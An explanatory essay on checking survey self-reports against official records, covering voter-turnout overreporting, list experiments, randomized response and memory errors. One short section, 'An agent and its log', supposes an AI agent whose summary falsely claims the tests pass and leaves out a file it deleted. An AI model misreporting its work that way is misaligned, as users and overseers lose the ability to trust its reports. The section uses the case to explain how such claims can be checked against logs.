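# Checking human self-reports against official records, and what this teaches about checking AI self-reports

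## How a self-report is checked against a record

A record check compares what people say about their own behaviour with evidence of that behaviour kept by someone else. The self-report is a statement such as "I voted in November" or "I saw a doctor twice last year". The record may be a voter file, a payroll file, a hospital's admissions book or a drug test result. Governments and scholars learn much of what they know about voting, health care, drug use and money by asking people, but the answers alone don't show which are true. Small record checks date back to the 1930s and larger ones to the 1940s.

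The method suits only some questions. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that a factual question has a true value for each person, which another source could, at least in theory, supply. Researchers cannot check reports of opinions this way, or reports of private behaviour that nobody recorded. Even with a good record, they disagree about what to conclude when it differs from the answer. People who build and use AI systems now face a similar problem, since these systems also describe their own work.

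### The Denver study

In the spring of 1949 the Opinion Research Center in Denver ran the study that later researchers treat as the classic of the field. Hugh Parry and Helen Crossley published its results in 1950, and *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a study of interviewing errors by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago, describes how it worked. The researchers drew 1,349 names from the City Directory and obtained 920 usable interviews. Their 45 interviewers, some experienced professionals and some university students, asked whether respondents were registered to vote, had voted in a series of recent elections, and had given to the Community Chest, a joint charity appeal. They also asked about library cards, driver's licences, cars, telephones, age, and whether respondents owned or rented their homes. The researchers then compared each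 person's answers with official records.

Agreement varied widely by question. About 2% of answers on having a telephone did not match the record, compared with 3% on owning a car and 4% on owning a home. The rate was about 10% for library cards and driver's licences, roughly 14% to 25% for voting, depending on the election, and 40% for the Community Chest.

The questions with the worst results in that list, on voting and the Community Chest, also had the weakest records, which NORC warned were open to doubt. The list is therefore not a reliable ranking of how much people like to look good. Measured accuracy can also depend heavily on the choice of record. Answers about age matched driver's licence records 92% of the time and voter registration records 83% of the time, a comparison that covered men only.

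### Crossing the report with the record

A record check on a yes-or-no behaviour has four possible outcomes. Kent Marquis, a survey methodologist, set out their logic in "Record Checks for Sample Surveys", a paper in *Background Papers*.

| | Record shows it | Record does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Person reports it | A: agreement | B: overreporting |
| Person does not report it | C: underreporting | D: agreement |

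Cells B and C hold the mismatches. Much of the survey literature calls any mismatch "misreporting", whatever its cause, so readers can easily confuse it with deliberate misreporting, which is knowingly giving a false answer.

A study's design determines which cells a researcher can fill, and so what the study can show. Marquis distinguishes three designs. In one, the researcher selects people whose records show the behaviour and asks them about it. During the Second World War, for instance, interviewers from the US Office of War Information visited 243 people who had recently cashed in war bonds, and 17% denied having cashed any. This design fills cells A and C and yields an underreporting rate, C/(A + C). It cannot detect false claims of the behaviour, because everyone in the sample has a record of it.

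Other researchers start with people who reported the behaviour and look for the record. In 1948 the Washington Public Opinion Laboratory searched the official lists for 299 people who said they had voted, and found 287 of them, or 96%. This kind of study fills only A and B, so it can measure the overreporting rate, B/(A + B), but not how many voters denied voting. The respondents had also agreed to a second interview, and NORC suspected that such cooperative people answer more carefully than most. Much later evidence supports this suspicion. In *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys*, Miller, Kalmbach and colleagues found less overreporting of voting among participants in a thirty-year study than in two one-off samples from 2016.

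The full design picks people without regard to either their answers or their records, and then obtains both for everyone. The Denver study fits this design because its names came from a directory, not from the library's or the registrar's files. Only a full design gives the survey's net error, (B − C)/(A + B + C + D), which is the amount by which the survey's total is too high or too low.

A one-way design can get even the direction of a survey's error wrong. In an example adapted from Marquis, 60 out of 100 people spent time in hospital in the past year. Of those 60, 55 report their stay and 5 do not. Of the other 40, 10 also report a stay, perhaps because they misremember an older one as falling within the past year. The survey therefore counts 65 patients, which is five too many. A researcher who used a one-way design and interviewed only the 60 known patients would find five missing reports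 and conclude that the survey undercounts hospital patients by about 8%.

Studies of doctor visits show this pattern. In three that started from medical records, people failed to report roughly a quarter, a third and a half of their known visits. Two that started from people's reports found reported visits that no record confirmed. In studies closer to the full design, overreporting and underreporting were about equal, and the net error may well have been near zero.

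Random slips also distort a one-way design. A mother might tell the interviewer that her son had his tonsils out, when it was her daughter. She has the number of operations in the family right, but if the check requires names to match, her answer puts one entry in cell B and another in cell C. In a full design the two errors cancel. A researcher who sees only one of the cells will mistake the slip for a systematic tendency to invent operations or to forget them.

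NORC distinguished gross effects, which add up every distorted answer, from net effects, in which distortions in opposite directions offset each other. A survey with a net error of zero can still contain many wrong answers, and so be useless for finding out which people went to hospital.

### The 2008 election, worked through

The 2008 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, or CCES, was an online survey of American adults with interviews before and after the presidential election. For Ansolabehere and Hersh, in *Validation* (2012), the data company Catalist searched its national database of voter registration records for the people who had taken part. Their analysis covers 26,181 respondents and turns on three percentages:

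- 84.3% of respondents said they had voted.
- 68.5% had a record of voting.
- 61.6% of all Americans eligible to vote cast a ballot for president.

The survey's answers therefore overstated turnout by 22.7 points. Of these, 84.3 − 68.5 = 15.8 points are the net difference between what respondents said and what their own records show. The other 68.5 − 61.6 = 6.9 points are there because, according to the records, the people in the survey voted at a higher rate than the public. This is selection bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey behave differently from those who do not.

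The 6.9-point estimate of selection bias is uncertain because it depends on which official turnout figure is used. The Current Population Survey, a government household survey, puts 2008 turnout among citizens at 63.6%, which would reduce the estimate to 4.9 points. Ansolabehere and Hersh prefer the 61.6% figure, and the survey's figure has the drawback of being based on self-reports too.

Subtraction can also hide a third source of error. *Why Does the ANES Overestimate Voter Turnout?* examines the 2012 face-to-face survey from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic series. The survey overstated turnout by at least 13 points. Overreporting accounted for 6 of them, nonresponse for 4, and the last 3 arose because being surveyed prompted some respondents to vote. Those respondents' records show that they voted. If the CCES interviews before the election had the same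 effect, the resulting votes would be included in the 6.9 points and mistaken for selection bias.

To see who produced the 15.8 points of mismatch, one has to look at recorded voters and recorded nonvoters separately. Among respondents with a record of voting, 99.1% said they had voted. Among those without one, 52.0% said so too. Applied to 100 typical respondents, these rates fill the four cells:

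| | Record of voting | No record of voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they voted | 67.9 (A) | 16.4 (B) | 84.3 |
| Said they did not | 0.6 (C) | 15.1 (D) | 15.7 |
| Total | 68.5 | 31.5 | 100 |

Of the 84.3 people who claimed to have voted, 67.9 had a record of it, and 67.9/84.3 gives the 80.6% that Ansolabehere and Hersh report. The mismatches lie almost entirely in cell B, a lopsidedness on which they build an argument about people's motives. (The table takes the records at their word. A real voter whose record Catalist failed to find would also land in B.)

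The table gives two error rates. Of the people who said they voted, 19.4% (16.4/84.3) had not, and of the people who did not vote, 52.0% said they had. A campaign worker who has a list of people who say they voted needs the first rate to estimate how many of them did. The second rate is the right one for studying how people answer when the truth is "no", because it excludes recorded voters, who could not falsely claim to have voted and whose inclusion would lower the rate.

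The share of false claimants also moves with turnout, even if nobody becomes more or less truthful. Let *t* be the share of respondents with a record of voting, and hold the other two rates at their 2008 values. The share of claimants who did not vote is then

0.520(1 − *t*) / [0.520(1 − *t*) + 0.991*t*].

At the actual *t* of 68.5% this comes to 19.4%. In a sleepy local election in which 40% of respondents voted, it would be 44%, and in one with 90% turnout, between 5 and 6%. Fewer nonvoters means fewer people who could make the false claim, and more voters among whom to lose them. (Nothing guarantees that the 52.0% itself would stay put, since the people who sit out a great national contest may not resemble those who skip a minor one.)

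The share of claimants with no record of voting can greatly understate changes in how often nonvoters claim to have voted. That share was 14.5% in the 1988 National Election Study, an in-person survey whose staff looked up votes at local election offices, and 19.4% in the 2008 sample. Over the same twenty years, the share of nonvoters who claimed to have voted doubled, from 25.3% to 52.0%. Much of this rise did not show up in the first measure because the 2008 sample contained more recorded voters.

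Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. *Measurement and Mismeasurement of the Validity of the Self-reported Vote* criticises earlier researchers for using either the share of people claiming to have voted who had not, or the share of all respondents whose answer did not match the record. Both measures depend heavily on the group's turnout. The paper recommends using the share of actual nonvoters who claim to have voted, because nonvoters are the "population at risk". Applied to the 1980 National Election Study, this measure gave a very different relation between education and overreporting. It also showed that Black respondents were only slightly more likely than white respondents to overreport, contrary to previous research.

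### What can produce a mismatch

None of these rates reveals why a given answer and a given record disagree. The candidates are these:

- The respondent knows the true answer and gives a more flattering one, which is deliberate misreporting and the plainest form of social-desirability bias.
- The respondent has forgotten the event, misdated it or confused it with another, and answers in good faith.
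- The respondent understands the question differently from the researcher, as when, in an example of Tourangeau's, some people take "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before.
- The interviewer writes down the wrong answer or makes one up, as four interviewers did in a secretly recorded experiment that NORC describes, each filling in answers to at least 18 questions they had never asked.
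- The office that keeps the record entered it wrongly, entered it late or has since deleted it, a possibility at the centre of *The Quality of Government Records and Over-estimation of Registration and Turnout*.
- The researcher has compared the respondent with somebody else's record (a false match), or has failed to find a record that exists (a missed match).

### An agent and its log

An AI agent's self-report can also be checked against a record. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as file readers and command lines. Suppose a user asks one to fix a fault in a program and then run the program's tests. As the agent works, the software around it logs every tool call and its result. When it finishes, the agent writes the user a summary saying that it has corrected the fault and that all the tests pass. The summary is the self-report and the log is the record.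 If the log contains no test run, the claim about the tests is an overclaim and belongs in cell B. If the agent deleted a file and left this out of its summary, the deletion belongs in cell C. A user who reads only the summary can't check it, just as a pollster without a voter file can't check whether respondents voted.

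## The view that people misreport to look good

In the 2008 survey, recorded nonvoters often said they had voted, while recorded voters almost never said they hadn't. The most common explanation is social-desirability bias. Americans admire voting as a civic duty, so only nonvoters have a reason to misreport whether they voted.

The same motive should make people underreport shameful behaviour, and researchers have found such underreporting. Locander, Sudman and Bradburn (1976) found that people underreported bankruptcies and drunk-driving charges. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite a meta-analysis in which 30 to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. Forgetting might explain why people leave out charges, and mixing up dates might explain why they report votes they didn't cast, but the wish to look good explains both errors.

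### The argument from the 2008 election

Ansolabehere and Hersh argue for this view by elimination. They consider what pattern of mismatches each rival explanation would produce and compare it with what they found.

False claims of voting outnumbered false denials by more than 25 to one. If people had just forgotten what they did, the errors should run in both directions. The sample had more than twice as many recorded voters as recorded nonvoters, so if both groups were wrong equally often, denials would outnumber false claims by more than two to one. The National Election Studies of 1980, 1984 and 1988 showed a similar imbalance, with 25% to 28% of nonvoters saying they had voted and at most 1.2% of voters saying they had not. Respondents in 2008 also had little time to forget, since 98% of the post-election interviews took place within two weeks of the election.

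This lopsidedness is strong evidence against simple forgetting, but weaker evidence against other innocent explanations. A regular voter who stayed home once could easily remember having voted, while few voters have a habit of abstaining that could cause the opposite mistake. Errors in matching people to records can also be lopsided. Holbrook and Krosnick (2009), in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, note that researchers are much more likely to miss a real voter's record than to find a record of a vote that never took place.

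Ansolabehere and Hersh therefore also compared answers with records on matters where people have less reason to lie. Catalist's files showed whether respondents had registered to vote and whether they had voted at a polling place on election day, early in person, or by mail. For some states, the files also included race or party registration.

| What the record shows | Respondents who said otherwise |
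|---|---|
| Did not vote | 52.0% |
| Voted | 0.9% |
| Not registered | 64.2% |
| Registered | 2.3% |
| Registered Democrat | 5.4% |
| Registered Republican | 6.7% |
| Independent or third party | 26.1% |
| White | 5.7% |
| Black | 4.9% |
| Voted early or by mail | 3.9% |
| Voted at a polling place | 15.0% |

Ansolabehere and Hersh estimate that bad records and wrong answers ordinarily make survey answers disagree with records 5 to 10% of the time. The rates for people who had not voted or not registered are many times higher. If respondents had been clicking through the survey without reading it, or if Catalist had often matched them to strangers, their answers on race and party, which Catalist had not used to find their records, should also have disagreed with the records far more often.

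Two of the figures fit the argument less well. About 15% of polling-place voters misstated their voting method, and 26% of people registered as independents or with a third party said they were registered Democrats or Republicans. Neither answer is obviously flattering, so surveys and records can disagree fairly often for other reasons, such as carelessness. Li (2022), in a study with R. Michael Alvarez, compared answers to a large survey after the 2018 election with official records and found that respondents who failed attention checks (questions planted to catch people who aren't reading) gave less accurate answers than those who passed.

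Ansolabehere and Hersh reply that different people make these mistakes. Personal traits including education, income and political interest account for 36% of the variation in who falsely claims to have voted, and 30% for registration. The same traits account for less than 2% of the variation in which polling-place voters misstate their method. They account for 30% of the variation in who misstates their party, but the strength of a person's partisanship accounts for most of that. Those respondents may have confused the party they support with the one on their registration form.

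People who overreport voting look much like voters. Among recorded nonvoters in 2008, each step up a five-level education scale was associated with a 6.9-point higher chance of claiming to have voted, or about 28 points from the bottom of the scale to the top, holding other traits constant. Higher income, stronger partisanship, more frequent churchgoing and, most of all, greater interest in public affairs were also associated with overreporting. The in-person surveys of the 1980s, whose staff had checked paper records by hand, gave similar results for all of these traits. Two such different procedures are unlikely to have produced the same clerical errors about the same kinds of people.

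Supporters of the social-desirability view expect this profile, because people who feel most strongly that they ought to vote have the most reason to be embarrassed when they don't. The profile also fits a memory explanation, since people who resemble voters have usually voted before.

To test whether bad records explained the apparent overreporting of voting, Ansolabehere and Hersh estimated three things for each county's voter list: the share of entries for people who had probably died or moved, the share of undeliverable mailing addresses, and the gap between the number of people marked as having voted and the number of ballots counted. Apparent overreporting did not rise with the share of outdated entries, and it was slightly lower where more addresses were undeliverable. It did rise with the gap between marked voters and counted ballots, as expected if officials had failed to mark some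 voters. But 97% of respondents lived in counties where that gap was under 10%, and 75% lived where it was under 2%.

They then divided respondents into four groups by the quality of their county's list. Each step up in education was associated with a 6.7-point rise in false claims in the counties with the best lists and a 6.4-point rise in those with the worst. Poor lists therefore can't explain why educated nonvoters are more likely than others to claim they voted. The test is weaker evidence of how many of the 52% really stayed at home, because a researcher can fail to find someone even on an excellent list.

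### The 2016 election

Enamorado and Imai (2020), in *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, studied a group for whom that objection has much less force. They searched a national voter file of more than 180 million entries for the respondents to two surveys of the 2016 election, the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the CCES. Some respondents appeared in the file as registered but with no vote recorded in 2016. A missed match could not explain why any of these matched nonvoters said they had voted.

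Between 31 and 34% of nonvoters in the ANES claimed to have voted anyway, as did 43 to 44% in the CCES. The ranges reflect two versions of the matching, one done by software alone and one in which people also reviewed the software's matches and threw out those that looked wrong. In the ANES, this review reduced the share of recorded voters who denied voting from 4.3% to 1.5%, which suggests that many of the apparent denials came from people matched to someone else's record. The share of nonvoters who claimed to have voted fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%.

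As in 2008, educated, partisan and politically interested nonvoters were the most likely to say they had voted. Enamorado and Imai did not find the strong links with age and religiosity that some older studies had reported.

The studies differ more on how much of the turnout gap comes from people falsely claiming to have voted. Enamorado and Imai attribute over 90% of the gap to overreporting in 2016. In the 2008 CCES the share was about 70% (15.8 of 22.7 points). Jackman and Spahn, in *Why Does the ANES Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, put it at just under half in 2012. They disagree partly because their designs differ. Enamorado and Imai could not measure how many votes the interviews had prompted, and their evidence on nonresponse came largely from people who dropped out between the two interviews. All three studies still find substantial overreporting, and in each it is the largest single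 component of the gap.

### Lying and self-image

These studies show that most errors flatter the respondent, and that errors are most common among people who care about politics. But some of these respondents may not have known their answers were false.

In their conclusion, Ansolabehere and Hersh describe the overreporters as people "who lie about their participatory history", but elsewhere they describe them as nonvoters "who like to think of themselves as voters". Someone of the second kind might hear "Did you vote?" as a question about what sort of citizen they are, and answer yes without trying to remember whether they voted in that election. The survey and a comparison with the voter file would show the same false claim in either case.

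Blair and colleagues object that the term "social-desirability bias" doesn't specify who wants to hear a particular answer, or why the respondent would care. The evidence is poor for the obvious candidate, the interviewer. Earlier researchers found similar rates of overreporting in face-to-face, telephone and mail surveys. Nonvoters in the 2008 CCES, which had no interviewer, were about twice as likely to claim they had voted as nonvoters questioned in person in the 1980s.

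Ansolabehere and Hersh suggest that online surveys attract people who know a lot about politics, and these people tend to overreport. Consistent with this, the 2016 CCES, which relied on volunteers, had a higher rate of false claims than the 2016 ANES, which recruited people from a sample of home addresses. Most ANES respondents also answered online that year.

Attempts to make nonvoting easier to admit have had mixed results. Holbrook and Krosnick describe several that didn't change the answers significantly. Abelson, Loftus and Greenwald asked some respondents about earlier elections before the latest one, so that they could show they usually voted, and told others that most people can't get to the polls every time. Presser asked people where their polling place was before asking whether they had voted, hoping to discourage bluffers. These failures are hard to interpret because nobody had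 shown that these changes reduced the pressure to look good. Asking about past votes may even have increased it, since a person who has just claimed a good record may want to live up to it. In a later experiment, which Ansolabehere and Hersh cite, questions that offered acceptable excuses for not voting cut overreporting by eight points.

### Letting people answer in secret

A more direct test is to let people answer without anyone being able to tell who said what. If nonvoters knowingly lie out of embarrassment, secrecy should lead some of them to admit they didn't vote, but if they believe they voted, it should make no difference.

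One method is the item count technique, also called a list experiment. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. In Holbrook and Krosnick's telephone survey, conducted in 2004, one group heard a list of four activities: owning a gun, giving to charity, seeing a film in a cinema and writing to a newspaper. The other group heard the same list plus voting in the 2000 presidential election. Respondents in both groups said how many of the activities they had done, but not which. Because the groups were random, they should have done about the same number of the original four activities on average, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share who voted.

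The averages were about 2.4 and 2.9, and the difference before rounding was 52.4%. In a third group, which interviewers asked directly, 72.0% said they had voted. The election was more than three years past, but faulty memories should have affected all three groups alike, so the gap of nearly 20 points is evidence that some people knew they hadn't voted and wouldn't tell an interviewer.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. The secret figure comes from subtracting one average from another, which makes it imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 29.4% to 75.3%, which includes 72.0%. The difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only because Holbrook and Krosnick used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

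They ran the same comparison in eight online surveys and found no significant effect.

| Survey | Asked directly | Item count |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 72.0% | 52.4% |
| Online, national panel, 2000 election | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| Online, national panel, 2002 election | 59.5% | 58.1% |
| Online, six volunteer panels combined | 69.9% | 66.8% |

Holbrook and Krosnick conclude that people feel less pressure to look good when no interviewer is listening. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why so many nonvoters in the CCES, an online survey, claimed to have voted. Perhaps they wanted to impress someone other than an interviewer, or believed they had voted. The item count surveys can't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked the respondents' voting records, so nobody knows how many had overreported.

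The randomized response technique uses a coin flip to keep a respondent's answer private. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, asked telephone respondents to flip a coin and keep the result to themselves. Respondents were to say whether they had voted in 2000 if they got heads, or answer a harmless question if they got tails, such as whether they had watched the late news the night before. The interviewer heard only "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question the respondent was answering.

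The researchers can still estimate turnout for the whole group. Let *y* be the share who said yes, *v* the turnout, and *z* the share who watch the late news, which another group had reported directly. Half the answers should concern voting and half the news, so *y* = ½*v* + ½*z*, which gives *v* = 2*y* − *z*. Of the 151 people who answered this version, 110 said yes, and *z* was 0.24, so estimated turnout was 2 × 110/151 − 0.24, or 121.7%.

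Since turnout can't exceed 100%, many respondents had evidently not followed the instructions. A second telephone version, with a different harmless question, gave 102.2%. The online surveys produced estimates of 81%, 87% and 102%, all well above what people reported when asked directly. Confusion does not seem to be the reason. In the online survey about the 2002 election, people who got tails only had to click "no", yet the estimate was furthest from the direct answers among college graduates (130% against 79%). Some of them may have disliked clicking "no" when they had voted.

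This failure casts doubt on the earlier successes of randomized response. In many studies people admitted to more drug use, cheating or theft under this technique than under direct questioning, and researchers took the higher figures as a sign of greater honesty. Holbrook and Krosnick point out that the technique may increase the number of yes answers whatever the question. Such an increase looks like candour when the question is about shameful behaviour, though it is plainly an error when the question is about voting. The one earlier study of turnout with this technique, by Locander and colleagues, did check answers against official records. It found as much overreporting among the 50 Chicago residents who answered under randomized response as among the 80 who were asked directly.

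The item count technique has a similar weakness. In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan tried it in New Zealand and London after the 2017 general elections. They looked up their respondents on the marked electoral rolls, which show who voted, so they could test the method on voters and nonvoters separately. Adding "voted in the election" to the list should raise the average count by exactly one among voters and by zero among nonvoters.

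Neither list got more nonvoters to admit that they hadn't voted, and both appeared to make some voters look like nonvoters. Overall, both lists were less accurate than asking directly. Kuhn and Vivyan attribute this to people making mistakes with the longer question or not bothering to count, and in London they found evidence that lack of effort played an important part.

Such mistakes can look like more honest answers. Suppose 72% of a sample would say they had voted, and a fifth of respondents, voters and nonvoters alike, pick a number at random. Their average pick is 2 on a four-item list and 2.5 on a five-item list, a difference of one half. The turnout estimate falls to 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 50%, or 67.6%. That is a drop of more than four points, in the direction researchers hoped for, though nobody has answered more truthfully. This is why Kuhn and Vivyan's own lists seemed to work before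 they used the individual records. Random answers on this scale would not produce the whole 20-point drop in the telephone survey, but they could have contributed to it.

The New Zealand and London results also don't prove that nonvoters believed their false claims. Random answers in a list experiment also make some nonvoters look like voters, and could have cancelled out a modest gain in honesty. Kuhn and Vivyan expect list experiments to do better than direct questions on more sensitive subjects, or where more people have something to hide, because the reduction in lying could then outweigh the added mistakes.

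### How false claims distort research

False answers can distort a survey's findings whether or not they are lies. Ansolabehere and Hersh found that people who said they had voted were 22 points more likely to hold a bachelor's degree than people who said they had not. When they used voting records instead, the difference was 10 points. Educated nonvoters had said they voted, which made voters look more different from nonvoters than they were. The survey answers also suggested that men had voted at a higher rate than women, when the reverse was true.

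False claims can also make an experiment seem to succeed. *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Voter Behavior* (Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2019) compares survey answers with official election results from the villages in a field experiment in Benin. Respondents overreported turning out and voting for the incumbent, and the bias was worse where the questions were more sensitive. The treatment appeared to work as the researchers had predicted when they used the survey answers, but the official results showed no effect.

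For example, suppose 60 out of every 100 people vote in each of two groups of villages. In the untreated group, 25% of the 40 nonvoters say they voted, so the survey shows turnout of 70%. In the other group, the treatment makes voting seem more important without getting more people to vote, and 35% of nonvoters say they voted. The survey shows turnout of 74%, and a researcher without official results would conclude that the treatment raised turnout by four percentage points.

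In Benin, overreporting varied with the treatment, so it did not cancel out when the two groups were compared. Ordinary forgetting does not easily explain this variation, since villagers in both groups should have forgotten at similar rates. Adida and colleagues consider the survey results consistent with social-desirability bias. But they compared village averages, so they could not identify which respondents had given false answers.

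## The view that people misremember

People can also give false answers that they believe. Someone who meant to vote but didn't may remember voting, and someone who last saw a doctor thirteen months ago may remember the visit as eleven months ago. The best evidence for this view comes from subjects on which people gain little by lying, and from errors that become more common as more time passes after the event.

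### How an honest answer goes wrong

Tourangeau divides answering a factual question into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving the relevant facts, making a judgement about them, and choosing an answer. Suppose an interviewer asks how often you have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. You first have to decide whether a telephone call counts as seeing a doctor, and which days the question covers. Working out the dates is harder than it sounds. Loftus and Marburger (1983) found that some people were wrong even about whether they had had a birthday in the last six months.

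At the next stage, retrieval, people forget some visits outright and merge others, for example by remembering two routine appointments as one. Linton tested her own memory of everyday events and found that failing to tell similar occasions apart was a major source of forgetting.

The third step is judgement. You may remember the visit clearly and still not know whether it took place twelve days ago or twenty. Researchers use "telescoping" to mean placing an event too recently, which brings an old visit into the period the question covers. Vivid or upsetting events are especially prone to this because they seem more recent than they are. When there are too many events to count, people often estimate the number from how easily examples come to mind.

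The last step is the only one where a person who knows the truth decides whether to tell it. They may leave something out to avoid embarrassment, or add something to avoid disappointing the interviewer.

An answer to a single question can contain several of these errors at once. Sudman and Bradburn's *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974) gives the example of a question about last year's income. A respondent may forget some dividends, leave out a gift from relatives because it doesn't seem like income, include money received the year before, and overestimate tips. The same respondent may also hide gambling winnings or inflate the total to impress the interviewer. Comparing the answer with a tax record would show only the sum of these errors.

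Forgetting and telescoping are mistakes about what happened or when. People can also be wrong about where a memory comes from, which psychologists call source confusion. In an example from Henkel and Mather, you remember locking the door but can't tell whether you did it or only imagined it. In *Overreporting*, a review of research on false claims of voting, Hardmeier and Fontana (2006) divide misremembering into source confusion and plain memory failure. A nonvoter could mistake a memory of planning to vote, or of voting at the same school hall in many past elections, for a memory of voting in this one.

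### Voting plans and voting habits

Robert Belli and colleagues developed this explanation of overreporting in a 1999 article. If they are right, a question that helps people distinguish voting from thinking about voting should reduce false claims.

The ANES has used a question that includes some of this help. As quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research to Reduce Over Reporting of Turnout* (2014), it begins with a statement that many people couldn't vote because they weren't registered, were sick or didn't have time. Respondents then choose among four answers: they did not vote, they thought about voting this time but didn't, they usually vote but didn't this time, or they are sure they voted.

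Belli, Moore and VanHoewyk reported a test of such wording in 2006. Interviewers telephoned a national sample of 1,464 Americans in the three months after the congressional elections of November 1998 and asked each respondent one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The standard version was the older ANES question. The short version added face-saving answers like those above. The long version added both those answers and prompts to jog the respondent's memory. Respondents who heard the long version were significantly less likely to say they had voted than those who heard either of the others.

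The memory prompts seem to explain the difference between the long and short versions, since both offered the face-saving answers, but such prompts can make it easier to admit not voting as well as to remember it. Hearing that memory is unreliable gives a respondent a respectable reason to say no, and a long preamble suggests that the interviewer wants the truth. The face-saving answers can also have both effects. "I usually vote" gives nonvoters an excuse, and it reminds habitual voters that they may not have voted this time. The experiment didn't check answers against voting records, so it can't show how many of the extra "no" answers were true.

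Later experiments have the same limits. *How to Survey About Electoral Turnout* (2018) combined a preamble with face-saving answer options and found that reported turnout fell by about seven percentage points on average. It had no voting records, and it changed the preamble and the answer options together.

The effect of delay is better evidence that people misremember, because the wish to look good shouldn't grow much in the months after an election. In one American National Election Studies report, 16.3% of people who had not voted in the 1986 congressional elections said soon afterwards that they had voted. In a follow-up survey in 1987, the figure was 39.8%. After the 1988 presidential election, the figure rose much less, from 26.5% to 29.9%, perhaps because people remember a presidential election better.

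However, the 1987 survey also tested new wordings meant to improve accuracy, and these may have affected the answers. Abelson described the results as negative in *Results of Experiment on Improving the Accuracy of Self-Reported Turnout*. The later report calls it an unsolved puzzle that memory should fade so fast and yet the new wordings should help so little.

The habit explanation predicts that people who falsely claim to have voted will often have voted in other elections. Researchers can test this against voting records. Presser and Traugott seemed to refute it in 1992, when they looked up respondents who had falsely claimed to have voted in 1976 and found that 88% had voted in neither 1972 nor 1974.

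Tsai (2016), in *Solutions to Turnout Over-Reporting*, re-examined the same data. The survey's staff had not found registration records for 394 of the 539 apparent overreporters, and Presser and Traugott had counted these people as nonvoters in all three elections. The other 145 had records showing that they missed the 1976 election, and 45% of them had voted in at least one of the two earlier elections. Many overreporters could therefore have confused 1976 with an earlier election, but only 12% of the 145 had voted in both earlier ones. Most of these people had no firm voting habit that could have misled them, though some may have remembered planning to vote as having voted.

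### Watching the news

Few people remember every evening they spent watching television, so a question about how often they watch the news is harder to answer from memory than one about a single election. The answers are also much less accurate. In 2000 the ratings company Nielsen estimated that 30 to 35 million Americans watched the network evening news on an average weekday, while answers to a large survey implied an audience of 85 to 110 million.

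People may overreport following the news because it is something a good citizen does. Prior, in *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*, tested for this social-desirability bias with experiments in a telephone survey of 916 Americans in 2005 and 2006. The first used the item count technique, which keeps each person's answer secret. When interviewers asked directly, 66% of people said they had watched a news programme the day before, compared with an estimated 71% under the secret method. If embarrassment had inflated the direct answers, the secret figure should have been lower. Prior takes this as evidence against social-desirability bias, although with only about 300 people in each group the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

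Laziness did not explain the errors either. Prior had interviewers ask some respondents to think for at least 15 seconds before saying how many days a week they watched the news. They averaged 4.9 days, compared with 4.7 for people who weren't asked to do this. When interviewers then told respondents that people often find this hard to estimate and asked them to think again, only 13% changed their answer, and almost half of those raised it.

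What did help was a hint about other people. Respondents who heard only a question about network news reported watching it on an average of 2.6 days in the past week. Others first heard one of these statements:

| Before the question, respondents heard that | Change in days reported |
|---|---|
| few Americans watch on a typical weekday evening | −0.5 |
| only one in ten Americans watches | −0.6 |
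| many Americans watch | −0.4 |

The first two results fit either explanation, since it is easier to admit to not watching the news when few others watch it. But if embarrassment were the cause, telling people that many Americans watch should make it harder to admit that they don't, and so raise their answers. In the last result, it lowered them. Prior concludes that people don't remember individual evenings and so guess, and that they guess better when prompted to compare themselves with others.

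An online survey in 2008 gave weaker support. In the whole sample, only the statement that few Americans watch had a significant effect. Among the slower half of respondents, who had more time to take in the introduction, that statement and the one-in-ten figure each lowered the answers by nearly 0.7 days. The crucial statement that many Americans watch lowered them by about 0.4 days, which was marginally significant.

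The hints had the largest effect on college graduates who follow politics closely, lowering their predicted answers by 24% to 55%. Similar people most often claim falsely to have voted. Prior suggests that they infer from their interest in politics that they must watch a lot of news. If so, they could overreport without wishing to impress anyone, and similar reasoning could explain why educated and politically engaged nonvoters say they voted.

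Prior had no viewing records for individual respondents, and most of the overreporting remained even after the most effective hint. People who were told that one American in ten watches on a given evening still reported watching about two days a week, though that figure implies an average of less than one. It is also uncertain whether the finding applies to voting, because people don't have to estimate a frequency to say whether they voted last November.

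### Hospital stays and doctor visits

In some record checks of doctor visits, people failed to mention up to half of the visits in their medical records. Survey designers blamed forgetting and changed their questionnaires to help people remember. Marquis objected that these one-way studies could only have found underreporting.

Studies that check in only one direction can also make random error look like a large bias. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people have been in hospital, and that all 100 remember and report this correctly. A clerk then mistakenly swaps the records of 20 patients with those of 20 people who were never admitted. A researcher who starts from the hospital's list will find that 20 of the 70 people on it, or 29%, deny having been there, and will conclude that patients forget. Another, who starts from the 70 people who reported a stay, will find no record for 20 of them and conclude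 that people invent hospital stays. Yet the survey's total of 70 patients is correct.

Two studies of hospital stays came close to checking everyone. Both found roughly equal rates of overreporting and underreporting, with one leaning slightly each way. Feather's 1972 study of doctor visits in Saskatchewan looked lopsided, with 46% overreporting and 14% underreporting, but the records were bills, and one bill could cover several visits. (All these studies date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so their rates may not hold today.)

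Marquis concluded that forgetting is not necessarily the main problem in health surveys. If omissions and false reports already balance, prompting people to remember more visits could push the total too high. Survey designers had often assumed that a questionnaire that drew more reports was better.

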